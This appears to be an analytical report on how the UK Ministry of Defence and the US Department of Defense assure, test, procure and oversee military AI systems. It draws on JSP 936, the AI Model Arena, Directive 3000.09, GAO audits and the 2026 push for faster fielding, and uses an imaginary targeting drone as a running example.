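In January 2025, the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* criticised what witnesses had called a "say-do gap". Ministers and commanders often spoke of AI as transformative, but few applications had got beyond small experiments, and the MOD still treated AI as "a novelty or a niche interest". In its 2022 strategy, the ministry had asked every part of defence to respond within six months. Two and a half years later, only the Army had published a full AI strategy of its own.

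The committee's inquiry was about adoption and left out safety and accountability because a House of Lords committee had just covered them, so its finding is not evidence that the MOD fails to assure its systems. Keith Dear told the inquiry that suppliers were waiting for specifications they could try to meet, and that vague ambitions rewarded marketing over real capabilities. The lack of specifications is also a problem for assurance, because testers need a specification to verify a system against.

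The committee's recommendations could also make assurance harder. It wanted the MOD to become more comfortable with risk and rapid development, and to work with smaller companies new to defence. These companies may build better models than traditional contractors, but many will never have written a safety case.

The committee published the government's reply, *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025), on 4 April. By October, the ministry had come close to the committee's view. Its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) states that AI "can no longer be treated as experimental" and refers readers to the April reply for more on training and central guidance. CSIS reports that 26 suppliers are under contract to provide decision support for the Army through a £900 million framework, and that the 2025 Spending Review set aside £4 billion for autonomy. The gap in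 adoption is therefore probably narrowing, which means more systems to assure.

### What the senior officers report

*Laying the Groundwork* summarises the first year of work by the Responsible AI Senior Officers. Seventeen organisations, from the Army and the Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, had nominated an officer. Each organisation must give the ministry's second most senior civil servant an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence an auditor could check.

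The Ministry of Defence says its implementation of responsible AI is at a "formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority were not yet using AI. Some had adapted the central assurance framework to their own work, which the ministry says makes it easier to build in the principles from the start. The work of turning the policy into practical guidance for particular uses was unfinished. In all the statements, the most significant challenge was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people.

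These are frank admissions for a public document, although the ministry is assessing itself. It also concludes that governance matches the level of AI activity. That can be consistent with the staff shortage if many organisations are still doing little with AI, but it would not stay true for long if spending rose faster than recruitment.

The officers ensure that their organisations have suitable processes and ways of escalating concerns, but they do not develop, test or certify systems. A good statement from the Army would therefore show that someone is responsible for checking the drone, but not that the drone is safe. The published summary does not give the number of systems the organisations reviewed or an example of one they delayed or rejected. The Defence Safety Authority later warned against treating governance activity as a sign that risk is controlled, and that warning applies here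 too. The ministry promises at the end to implement the report's recommendations, but the published version does not list them.

### Testing suppliers' models side by side

The AI Model Arena, a platform where suppliers show what their models can do and the ministry compares the results, produces more direct evidence. The Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced the pilot in November 2025. The Defence AI Centre developed the platform with Advai, a British company, and a government investment fund. It builds on earlier work in which the Royal Navy compared models from several suppliers. The platform can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, against requirements drawn from sources such as JSP 936. It went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*.

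By September, the Arena had a task much like the imaginary drone's. The Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice* invited suppliers to compete to provide the computer vision for a swarm of autonomous land-warfare drones, starting with the detection of military objects. Stotles' *UK4 Notice*, a copy on a tender website, gives a value of £2.5 million. The competition has three stages:

- From 16 September to 11 October, suppliers run their models on a set task and dataset.
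- From 14 to 30 October, those who progress work with military users on increasingly representative data.
- In early 2027, the suppliers selected develop their models further and show whether they are suitable for continued work.

This clearly improves on choosing from written proposals. Suppliers can see the task, which addresses the complaint about missing specifications, and the ministry gets results that do not come from the suppliers' own tests.

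A competition's scores still need careful reading, because picking the best of many models flatters the winner. Suppose 100 models all have a true error rate of 10 per cent, and each one faces 1,000 pictures. Chance alone spreads their measured rates around 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 0.95 percentage points

The best of 100 independent results is typically about two and a half standard deviations from the average, so the winner would score about 7.6 per cent even though it is no better than the others. The effect will be smaller if the models are all tested on the same pictures, because their errors will overlap. Feedback can add to the problem, because a supplier that adjusts its model against the same pictures may improve its score without making the model better at the task. The MOD can deal with both problems by retesting the winner on new pictures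 that a separate team has kept back, as its own directive already implies.

In the launch announcement, the ministry describes the Arena as a way to sort models "ahead of the more comprehensive testing associated with pre-deployment stages". Those later stages have to test the detector on the drone's own computer and, if people review its proposals, how those people behave. CSIS points out that there is no defined process for using the Arena's results in monitoring after deployment. It wants the results to fill in the model card and serve as a baseline, so that a drop in performance once the model is in service prompts a new evaluation. CSIS also calls for permanent funding and a published plan of future tests.

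### From directive to contract

JSP 936 binds MOD staff, but companies have to meet its requirements only if their contracts include them. CSIS argues that the ministry has not yet worked out how to write them into contracts. The directive requires monitoring and renewed assurance after a model changes, but neither has become a concrete contract term. The MOD's standard intellectual property conditions were designed for patents, designs and technical documents, not for training data or model weights, the learned numbers that determine what a network does.

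Suppose the Army buys 500 of the imaginary drones and the supplier then goes bankrupt. The enemy starts using a new kind of net, and the detector misses half the vehicles under it. Without the weights, the training data and the right to use them, the Army cannot retrain the detector, even though JSP 936 clearly requires it to keep performance acceptable.

CSIS proposes that a neutral third party hold copies of the data and weights in case a supplier fails or refuses access. Suppliers would also have to disclose which outside models and components they use. Each round of development on the new fast track would have to produce evidence in proportion to its risk. Contracts would set aside money for monitoring and retraining, and would specify in advance which signs, such as falling performance or operator reports, prompt a decision to retrain.

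The diagnosis is persuasive, and part of the problem is the directive. CSIS refers to a right of access to weights and training data under JSP 936, but the MOD only recommends that contracts "consider" access to data, algorithms and models. A programme office could therefore consider access, decide it is too expensive and still comply.

Two of the remedies need more work. CSIS wants a quicker route for routine updates, including retraining on fresh data from the same operating conditions. That would save time, but a model can lose an old skill during this kind of retraining, so the quicker route would have to keep the tests of existing behaviour. CSIS also wants the Responsible AI Senior Officers to make routine decisions about retraining, but the ministry calls their role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". Someone in the programme office who sees the test results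 is probably better placed to decide.

In October 2025, before CSIS made its case for common contract clauses, the Ministry of Defence reported a "pressing need for more consistent contract terms" and encouraged senior officers to work on them with commercial teams. It also suggested that organisations use government questionnaires and model cards when buying from suppliers. The ministry and CSIS agree that the terms are inadequate, but the ministry encourages its organisations to improve their contracts, while CSIS wants clauses that all of them would use.

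### The four degrees of uptake

The Model Arena comes closest to the fourth degree, because officials examine test results while they can still reject a supplier. However, they are only deciding who continues in a competition, and the decision about whether to field the drone comes later.

| Instrument | Degree of uptake on the public record | Evidence that would show more |
|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 Part 1 | Required for hazard analysis, separate data sets and verification; recommended for the four data properties; AMLAS not mentioned | A project that officials held back because its evidence fell short of the directive |
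| Drafts of Part 2 | Recommended to MOD staff | Publication of the assurance questions, with examples of answers that failed |
| AI Practitioner's Handbook | Recommended to MOD teams and suppliers | Contracts that demand completed model and system cards |
| Senior officers' annual statements | Required of each organisation; they cover its processes, not individual systems | An audit of a statement against the organisation's projects |
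| AI Model Arena | Checked before officials decide which suppliers progress | Use of the results when the MOD accepts a system and monitors it in service |
| Contract terms for AI | Recommended in general form | Standard clauses on data, weights and retraining in signed contracts |

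## What does US defence guidance take from assurance research?

US defence guidance has adopted several ideas from assurance research, including testing across the full range of operating conditions and monitoring a system after delivery. It draws much less on research into how to argue from evidence to a conclusion. The binding documents mainly require plans, tests and approvals. Some officials have proposed a process built around an assurance case, but programme offices don't have to follow it.

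### The documents a programme office faces

The United States has no single equivalent of Britain's JSP 936. Lugo and Davis list 20 documents that a team on the Software Acquisition Pathway might have needed in November 2025. Only five are specifically about AI, and these supplement the core rules. The table shows the main documents on their list, along with the directive on autonomous weapons and a 2024 manual on testing AI.

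| Document | Subject | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Design, testing and approval of autonomous weapons | Binding |
| Instruction 5000.02 | The overall acquisition framework | Binding |
| Instruction 5000.87 | The Software Acquisition Pathway | Binding on programmes that use the pathway |
| Instruction 5000.89 | Test and evaluation of all kinds of systems | Binding |
| Manual 5000.101 | Operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems | Binding on the programmes it covers |
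| Instructions 5000.90 and 5010.44 | Cybersecurity; intellectual property and data rights | Binding |
| Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (2022) | Putting the department's ethical principles for AI into practice | Department policy, but the software pathway has no required document or review for it |
| Responsible AI Toolkit (2023) | Checking projects against those principles | Voluntary |
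| Test strategy framework and AI testing guidance (2024) | Measures and conditions for testing AI | Advisory |
| White House budget office memorandum M-25-22 (2025) | Federal purchases of AI | Binding on agencies in general, but perhaps not for weapons |

The toolkit and the testing guidance come from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI policy. The guidance covers measures for systems whose results vary and ways to describe how performance changes with operating conditions. The general instruction on testing gives less detail on both. A programme office that reads only the binding instructions could therefore write a test plan suited to conventional software.

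Under the budget office's memorandum, an agency that evaluates a product independently should use test data that the vendor cannot access and that resemble the data the product will handle in use as closely as possible. York's AMLAS sets similar conditions for its verification data.

It has also been unclear who is responsible for what. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) examined how the CDAO had taken over from four earlier organisations. The office should have had a formal charter by June 2022, but the charter was still a draft two years later. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the earlier organisations, and the draft policies dealt with only six of those documents. The CDAO and the department's chief information officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant.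 The Inspector General postponed a planned review of how the CDAO buys AI, so the evaluation is evidence of unclear responsibilities but not of badly tested systems.

### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The department issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a decision flowchart and a working group, but no major limits on developing autonomous weapons.

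The 2023 text of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Developers have to verify and validate the hardware and software rigorously and test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent.

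As written, this is the fourth degree of uptake, because officials examine the evidence while they can still refuse. But the directive does not specify a number of trials or require an assurance case. A programme could give the reviewers good test results without explaining why those results should hold in the field.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The imaginary drone's detector only proposes vehicles, and an operator approves each attack, so the drone would count as semi-autonomous. The testing requirements would apply, but the two senior reviews would not. If the army removed the operator, the drone would need both reviews, even with the same detector. The classification doesn't depend on how well operators do their job, so a drone would still be semi-autonomous if its operators approved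 half of its wrong proposals.

Legislative text recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the Department of Defense to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver. The department would have to describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and state how long it expects the waiver to last.

The directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026 the president signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July. A programme office therefore needs to check which version applies to it.

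Much of the debate about the update concerns definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, although software increasingly decides what such weapons strike. CSIS wants the definition to include any software that can select and engage targets without an operator. That would cover a program that assigns strikes to hundreds of drones, but not the imaginary drone's detector or any other system that needs a person to approve its proposals. Just Security prefers tighter wording to a new definition, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

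### A claims-based process from inside the department

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, April 2025) is the official American work closest to an academic assurance case. It proposes an assurance process for any defence system that contains AI. Five of its seven authors worked at the CDAO, and the others worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

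Kapusta and colleagues wanted to solve the problems that arise when different teams check a system separately. A cybersecurity team may look for familiar weaknesses in a robot's software while a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither may consider that an enemy could put a printed patch on a wall that makes the robot's vision system steer it into people. Separate checks also waste time, because developers repeat tests and rewrite the same report for different offices. Kapusta and colleagues would put all the evidence into one case to support the claim that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk throughout its life, as long as it operates within its defined scope.

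The first phase is to prepare for assurance. The drone team would open an assurance plan and describe the need to find armour on farmland in daylight. It would then document the system, including foreseeable misuse such as flying after dusk, and the parts specific to AI, such as the detector's training data and the operator's role. Next, it would divide the top claim into smaller ones: the detector finds enough armour to be useful, wrong proposals stay within the limit, operators catch most of the rest, and painted vehicles do not fool the system. For each claim, the team would decide in advance what kind of evidence the claim needs, who will review the case and who can accept it. The plan must also set out how the team will monitor and reassess the drone in service.

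The second phase, establishing assurance, is a loop in which the team plans an assessment, carries it out, analyses the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked. If a trial shows that operators accept half of the proposals that are really lorries under tarpaulins, the team might have the drone take a second picture from another angle, and then repeat the trial. Each round adds evidence to the case. The loop ends when the people named in the plan have reviewed the case and accepted the top claim.

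The third phase, maintaining assurance, lasts as long as the drone is in use. The team monitors performance, collects reports from operators, controls which version of the model each drone carries and investigates accidents. It reassesses the drone regularly, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears. If a finding is serious enough, the team returns to an earlier phase.

This has the structure of an academic assurance case. It is broader than AMLAS because it covers usefulness, cybersecurity and law as well as safety, and unlike SACE, it continues after the system enters service. For the drone, one advantage is that the weak assumption about operators would be a claim in the same case as the detector's error rate.

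However, the process is much less specific than AMLAS about evidence. AMLAS provides argument patterns and requires verification data that the developers have not seen. Kapusta and colleagues leave the methods, the acceptable level of risk and most of the responsibilities to the developers and their organisation. A team could follow every step and still let the people who trained the detector choose its test images.

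Kapusta and colleagues consider a system assured once the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. This definition is also questionable, because officials accepted the Nimrod's safety case even though the aircraft was not safe. York's approach depends on people's judgement too, but the GSN standard gives reviewers a way to attach objections to particular claims. Kapusta and colleagues describe no equivalent. Their review step could include one if the assurance plan required reviewers to record the strongest objection to each claim and the team's answer.

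The process has no official standing. The department cleared the paper for public release, but that does not amount to adopting it, and the paper is not among the 20 documents that Lugo and Davis list. Kapusta and colleagues say that programmes would need more detail before they could use the process. Direct influence from York is also hard to find. The paper cites no York work and draws on MITRE's own earlier process, the military safety standard MIL-STD-882E and guidance from civilian standards bodies. One of those sources is an international standard on the vocabulary of assurance, so the two traditions may share some origins.

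### An invented targeting programme

Lugo and Davis tested the existing rules by applying them to an imaginary programme. The programme's system combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. It has to run near the front, where connections are poor, so updates and tests are harder to arrange. For comparison, they applied the same rules to conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

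The study followed both programmes through five planning problems and assessed whether the documents gave a team clear guidance. Support was rated explicit if a document gave a direct instruction, such as a required entry in a plan or a trigger for a decision, partial if the guidance was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and absent if there was no meaningful guidance. The AI programme received one explicit rating, four partial and none absent.

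| Problem | Support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance and data rights | Partial | Minimum requirements for recording where training data came from, checking labels, tracking versions and delivering data for retraining |
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | AI-specific advice is outside the core rules, so a team can overlook it |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model, software and settings |
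| Management in service | Partial | Standard signs of drift, and triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required plan or review to check that people can supervise and override the system |

The explicit rating for testing is weaker than it looks because Lugo and Davis count advisory documents as well as binding ones. They gave this rating because the CDAO's guidance fills the gaps in the core instructions. The department recommends AI-specific testing methods but, on this evidence, does not require them. Lugo and Davis do not list Manual 5000.101, which could strengthen the rating for programmes it covers.

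Some of the partial ratings may be generous too. One rating covers both data rights and label quality, but the documents provide a strong basis for negotiating data rights and contain little about label quality. The rating for management in service draws much of its support from M-25-22, which covers monitoring, independent evaluation and returning to an earlier version. The White House memorandum treats M-25-22's companion, M-25-21, as guidance for systems outside national security, and orders a separate policy for national security systems. A targeting system is almost certainly a national security system. If M-25-22 has the same limit, the invented programme has less support than its rating implies.

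The gap in traceability would matter most after an accident. Suppose the imaginary drone proposes an ambulance as a target and the operator approves the attack. Without a record of exactly which data, settings and model went into that release, investigators may be unable to tell whether the cause was a software fault, poisoned training data, a tampered model or a component from another supplier. The army also could not be sure that going back to the previous version would remove the fault.

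Lugo and Davis propose a new branch of the software pathway for AI, alongside the existing ones for applications and embedded software. Each programme on it would add an annex on training and test data to its data strategy. Its support plan would state what triggers monitoring, retraining, a return to an earlier version or renewed approval. Programmes would have to keep records of each release and provide for human oversight. Reviewers would also gather lessons at fixed points, so that offices could use each other's solutions.

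A trigger can be quite simple. Suppose operators normally reject 10 per cent of the drone's proposals, and the army's drones make 200 proposals a week. The expected number of rejections is 20, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2

The team could order a new evaluation whenever operators reject 33 or more proposals in a week, about three standard deviations above the average. If the proposals are independent, chance alone would trigger a new evaluation in fewer than one week in 100. The rule would catch a detector that had started to propose lorries, but not one that had stopped detecting tanks under a new kind of net, because operators can't reject proposals that the detector never makes. Analysts would have to search a sample of the footage themselves to find the missed tanks.

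The exercise examined the rules as written, so it doesn't show what programme offices do. One of the two researchers, who had worked in defence acquisition, made all the coding judgements, so nobody knows whether a second expert would have agreed. The scenario stops at the end of planning, before any supplier has built or tested anything. Lugo and Davis found the rules generally adequate for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps are specific to AI, but the same person judged both cases. The department has since revised the instruction on the overall framework, in April 2026. The reported gaps are easier to trust than the ratings, because anyone can check whether an instruction requires, for example, a record of label quality.

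### Evidence from real purchases

Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, has looked at actual contracts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviews 13 purchases by four federal agencies, including four on the defence side:

- Maven, which analyses imagery to identify potential targets for people to assess.
- Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to provide shared AI infrastructure and testing services.
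- Cyclops, which is meant to improve targeting on the XM-30 combat vehicle.
- NIPRGPT, a chatbot from the Air Force.

Maven had problems in the second phase of procurement, writing the technical requirements. The department first funded it without well-defined requirements, to get the capability quickly. Officials then found they could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries they needed, because the contracts did not require them. They have since been adding measures and performance requirements for the models before awarding follow-on contracts. They also learned to give several suppliers small contracts and test their products before committing to larger purchases.

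Maven also had trouble with data rights. Its staff held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers to work out which rights they needed, and afterwards still wanted more training on the contract clauses. Lugo and Davis rate the rules on planning for data rights as one of the stronger parts of the guidance, but Maven's experience suggests that a rule can clearly require a team to plan for these rights and still leave it unsure which ones to ask for.

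The Army rejected proposals for the XM-30 because of their cost. Licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year would have come to more than $500 million a year for the fleet, so it began looking for cheaper arrangements. Linchpin's officials told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model but forget the infrastructure that supports it afterwards. A programme that has run out of money for its model is unlikely to pay for monitoring and retraining, even if its assurance plan includes them.

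GAO also found that the department had no systematic way of collecting lessons from AI purchases, because its policies did not require one. Officials across the agencies said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation that it require staff to record lessons, including good contract clauses, and submit them to a shared federal repository.

These cases support the Purdue findings on requirements and data, but GAO chose them for variety, so they do not show how common the problems are. Some of the contracts date from 2018, before the software pathway and the CDAO's testing guidance existed. Maven's early troubles therefore show the need for guidance better than they show whether today's guidance works.

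A later GAO report addresses more directly whether programmes follow the guidance. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, wrote in October that, according to officials, the department's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines. The projects that GAO surveyed included weapons that recognise targets and counter camouflage, two tasks much like the imaginary drone's. Much of the guidance on responsible AI is voluntary, so a project can depart from it without breaking a rule, but this still means that published guidance may not describe practice.

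### New methods from the White House and Congress

The White House memorandum of June 2026 also orders standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI in national security. The director of national intelligence and the department, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, had 120 days, until early October, to submit the methods for review. They are to be published after the review, but only "where appropriate", so outside researchers may never see some of them.

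The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Under SACE, the drone could stop proposing vehicles at dusk, and a tester who applied the memorandum's definition literally might mark that down as a loss of performance. The new methods therefore need to count a safe handover as acceptable behaviour, or they could reward a detector for guessing in poor light.

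Separately, Congress required the department, in Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, to create a cross-functional team for assessing and overseeing AI models by 1 June 2026. A department-wide framework for assessing models is due by 1 June 2027. After cuts to its testing staff, the department may struggle to apply a demanding framework to every model it uses, so it will probably have to concentrate on the riskiest. The framework could also require programme offices, for the first time, to give the argument behind their evidence. If it requires only benchmark scores and a checklist, an office could comply without explaining why results from a test range should hold in a war.

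## What happens to assurance when the Pentagon speeds up buying?

While Congress was asking for a framework to assess AI models, the US Department of Defense was removing rules that slowed it down. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to adopt AI as if it were at war. He also ordered the creation of a board with power to waive many of the department's own requirements, including those on testing. He had already cut most of the civilian posts in the office that oversees operational tests.

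### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth set out his orders in a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and started seven "pace-setting projects", from AI agents for battle management to a service that gives three million staff access to commercial models. He wanted a first demonstration of each project within six months.

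One order requires the department's AI office, the CDAO, to arrange deliveries of commercial models so that the newest can be in use within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat this as "a primary procurement criterion", which favours suppliers who deliver quickly. The order doesn't oblige a commander to use every new model, and Hegseth didn't specify what testing should happen during the 30 days. The rule wouldn't cover a detector that a supplier trained specially for the imaginary drone, because it would have no public release.

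In another order, which affects far more systems, Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and the approvals that software needs to run on military networks. He told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

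The law requires the operational testing office to approve the operational test plans of major weapons programmes (GAO, *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2025), and the board cannot waive that requirement. But it could apparently waive the department's own general instruction on testing and its manual on testing AI. The directive on autonomous weapons is also a department document, though it has its own waiver procedure.

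The memo also changes what programmes must prove. The CDAO must track how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and future funding depends mainly on use and effect. Hegseth doesn't ask for error rates, so a drone that flew every day could score well on use even if its operators rejected half of its proposals.

### What NSPM-11 assigns

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, makes assurance one of four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, and accountability. Agencies must ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and that no company or adversary can disable or secretly alter a system that the armed forces depend on. Assurance is therefore partly a matter of control over suppliers, and even a very accurate model would fall short if its maker could switch it off.

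In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) object that the memorandum does not name an office responsible for assurance or direct funding to assurance. The White House text supports only part of this objection.

| Task | Who has to do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with baseline security practices | Director of national intelligence, defense secretary and head of the National Security Agency | 120 days |
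| Standard methods for testing and evaluation | Defense secretary, through the head of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence | 120 days |
| A roadmap for computing resources, including an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the budget director | 90 days |
| Research on reliability, robustness and control | All agencies concerned | None |

Named officials therefore have to write a strategy and methods, but no office has to test a particular model before anyone uses it. Kane and Chaudhry are right that the memorandum assigns no money, and all of its orders depend on funding from Congress. The two also attribute a one-month deadline for deploying models to NSPM-11, but the public text has none. It requires agencies to update their procurement so that they can adopt advanced models rapidly.

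### Cuts at the operational testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. The office oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", which he expected would save $300 million a year.

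GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examines the effects. Between January and June 2026, the auditors compared staffing data from before and after the order, reviewed documents and interviewed officials. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* adds that 106 of the original posts were filled.

| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
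| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Posts for land warfare | 19 | 4, then 5 |
| Weapons programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | 173 (fiscal year 2025) |

After the cuts, the office had nearly four programmes for each authorised civilian post, up from about two, even though its list of programmes was shorter. Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in fields they didn't know well. They also lost access to a contractor's store of test data for about two months.

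The office's coverage is thinnest on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track that lets programmes skip some of the usual steps. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to extend its oversight there. In February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff worried that the armed services could choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. If the army bought the imaginary drone this way, its own testers might still examine it, but the office probably wouldn't check their work.

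The staffing figures are reliable, but much of the evidence about their effect comes from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office. The list is also shorter partly for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests and cancelled programmes. GAO reports a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but no confirmed case of this happening.

GAO made no formal recommendations but raised questions for Congress, including whether the law should explicitly require oversight of fast-track programmes and whether the department needs its own store of test data. The department replied only with technical comments. The testing office is analysing its workload.

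The public can also see less of the office's work. In a letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July. Outsiders could read test findings on major weapons in those reports. Without them, it is harder to tell whether uptake reached the fourth degree, in which someone checks the evidence before a decision.

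### Three of ten posts filled

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, covers the department's Responsible AI programme, which is meant to make AI safe and trustworthy. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the programme at the CDAO, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished.

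The council that coordinates the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials from four parts of the department had problems in those months that the council could have helped with. For example, Air Force staff building their own oversight system struggled to find out what others were doing. The council has since resumed meeting, but GAO thinks it could lapse again because it has no charter.

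GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services and Cyber Command, about one AI use case each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports their answers.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Did any requirements for the system match the department's Responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Will someone monitor its outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven said yes; three did not know |
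| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes; four said no |
| Does guidance provide for an oversight body? | Nine had set one up or begun to |

These answers describe ten systems out of at least 378, and GAO warns against generalising from them. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth issued his strategy, so it can't show the strategy's effects. The survey found that several projects had gaps in monitoring and risk analysis before the pressure for speed increased. The Air Force also complained that suppliers' proprietary models gave it too little information about their data and algorithms, the problem Powell and Oswald had studied in Britain.

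GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email. GAO also wants Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on its AI workforce and on collaboration.

Since August 2025, the CDAO, which promotes Responsible AI, has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees developmental testing and runs the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive test requirements. Putting all three responsibilities under one official could speed up sensible compromises, but it leaves fewer people who can object from outside.

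In November 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and moved its public resources to a new website, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Experts have since urged it to share more of the information that the CDAO used to provide, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

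### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Someone can hold this view and still value tests, because delay can also lead to deaths when troops have to keep fighting with the equipment they have while testers work. GAO found in June 2025 that the expected average time for 79 major programmes to deliver a first capability was about 12 years, up from about 10 years in 2019.

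The old rules also suit hardware better than AI. Traditionally, the department has completed a weapon's first operational tests late in development, on units from an early production run. That is reasonable for an aircraft whose design will hardly change. But if an AI supplier released a new model every three months and a test took six, testers would always report on a model two versions old. Kane and Chaudhry accept this criticism and think many barriers should have been removed long ago.

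Use in the field can also provide evidence that a test range can't, because the weather, terrain and enemy are real. Hegseth wants developers to get feedback from operators within days.

A rough calculation shows when these arguments succeed. Suppose a sound version of the drone would save three soldiers' lives a month. There is a one-in-five chance that it has a serious fault, which would cost ten lives a month until someone discovered it. Two months of testing would certainly reveal the fault. If T is the number of months it would take to discover the fault in the field, then:

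- expected cost of testing first: 0.8 × 3 × 2 = 4.8 lives
- expected cost of fielding now: 0.2 × 10 × T = 2T lives

With these invented figures, the army should field the drone at once if it would find a fault within 2.4 months, and test it first if finding one would take longer.

The case for speed therefore depends heavily on monitoring, and some errors are much easier to notice than others. A tank that the detector missed may reveal itself by firing. But if an operator wrongly approves an attack on a civilian lorry, the army may record a destroyed military vehicle and never learn of the mistake. For errors like that, T could be very long, and more flying would not shorten it unless someone investigated the strikes. Teams also have to share what they learn in the field with other teams, and the department had no system for that when GAO reviewed its AI purchases.

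### Distrust and excessive trust

Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed evaluation can cancel out the benefit to the army of buying a system quickly. If nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and then bypass it. They also warn that operators may instead defer to a model because its recommendations are fluent and precise.

These warnings are compatible, because in both cases operators don't know when to rely on the system. An operator who knows that the drone's detector misses one in five vehicles in forest, but only one in 100 in desert, can search the forest footage by eye. Without those figures, the operator might trust the detector everywhere until it missed a tank, then stop trusting it altogether.

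Experience so far gives little support to the plausible prediction that operators will bypass AI systems. By Kane and Chaudhry's own account, US forces used a language model in Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first day of the Iran campaign. Operators evidently didn't avoid that system, but heavy use doesn't show that their trust in it was justified. To find out, the department could mix known errors into the system's recommendations during exercises and compare how often operators accept right and wrong ones.

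Removing rules also appears not to have been enough to produce results. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating the pace-setting projects and made no statement about their status. In May, the department increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models.

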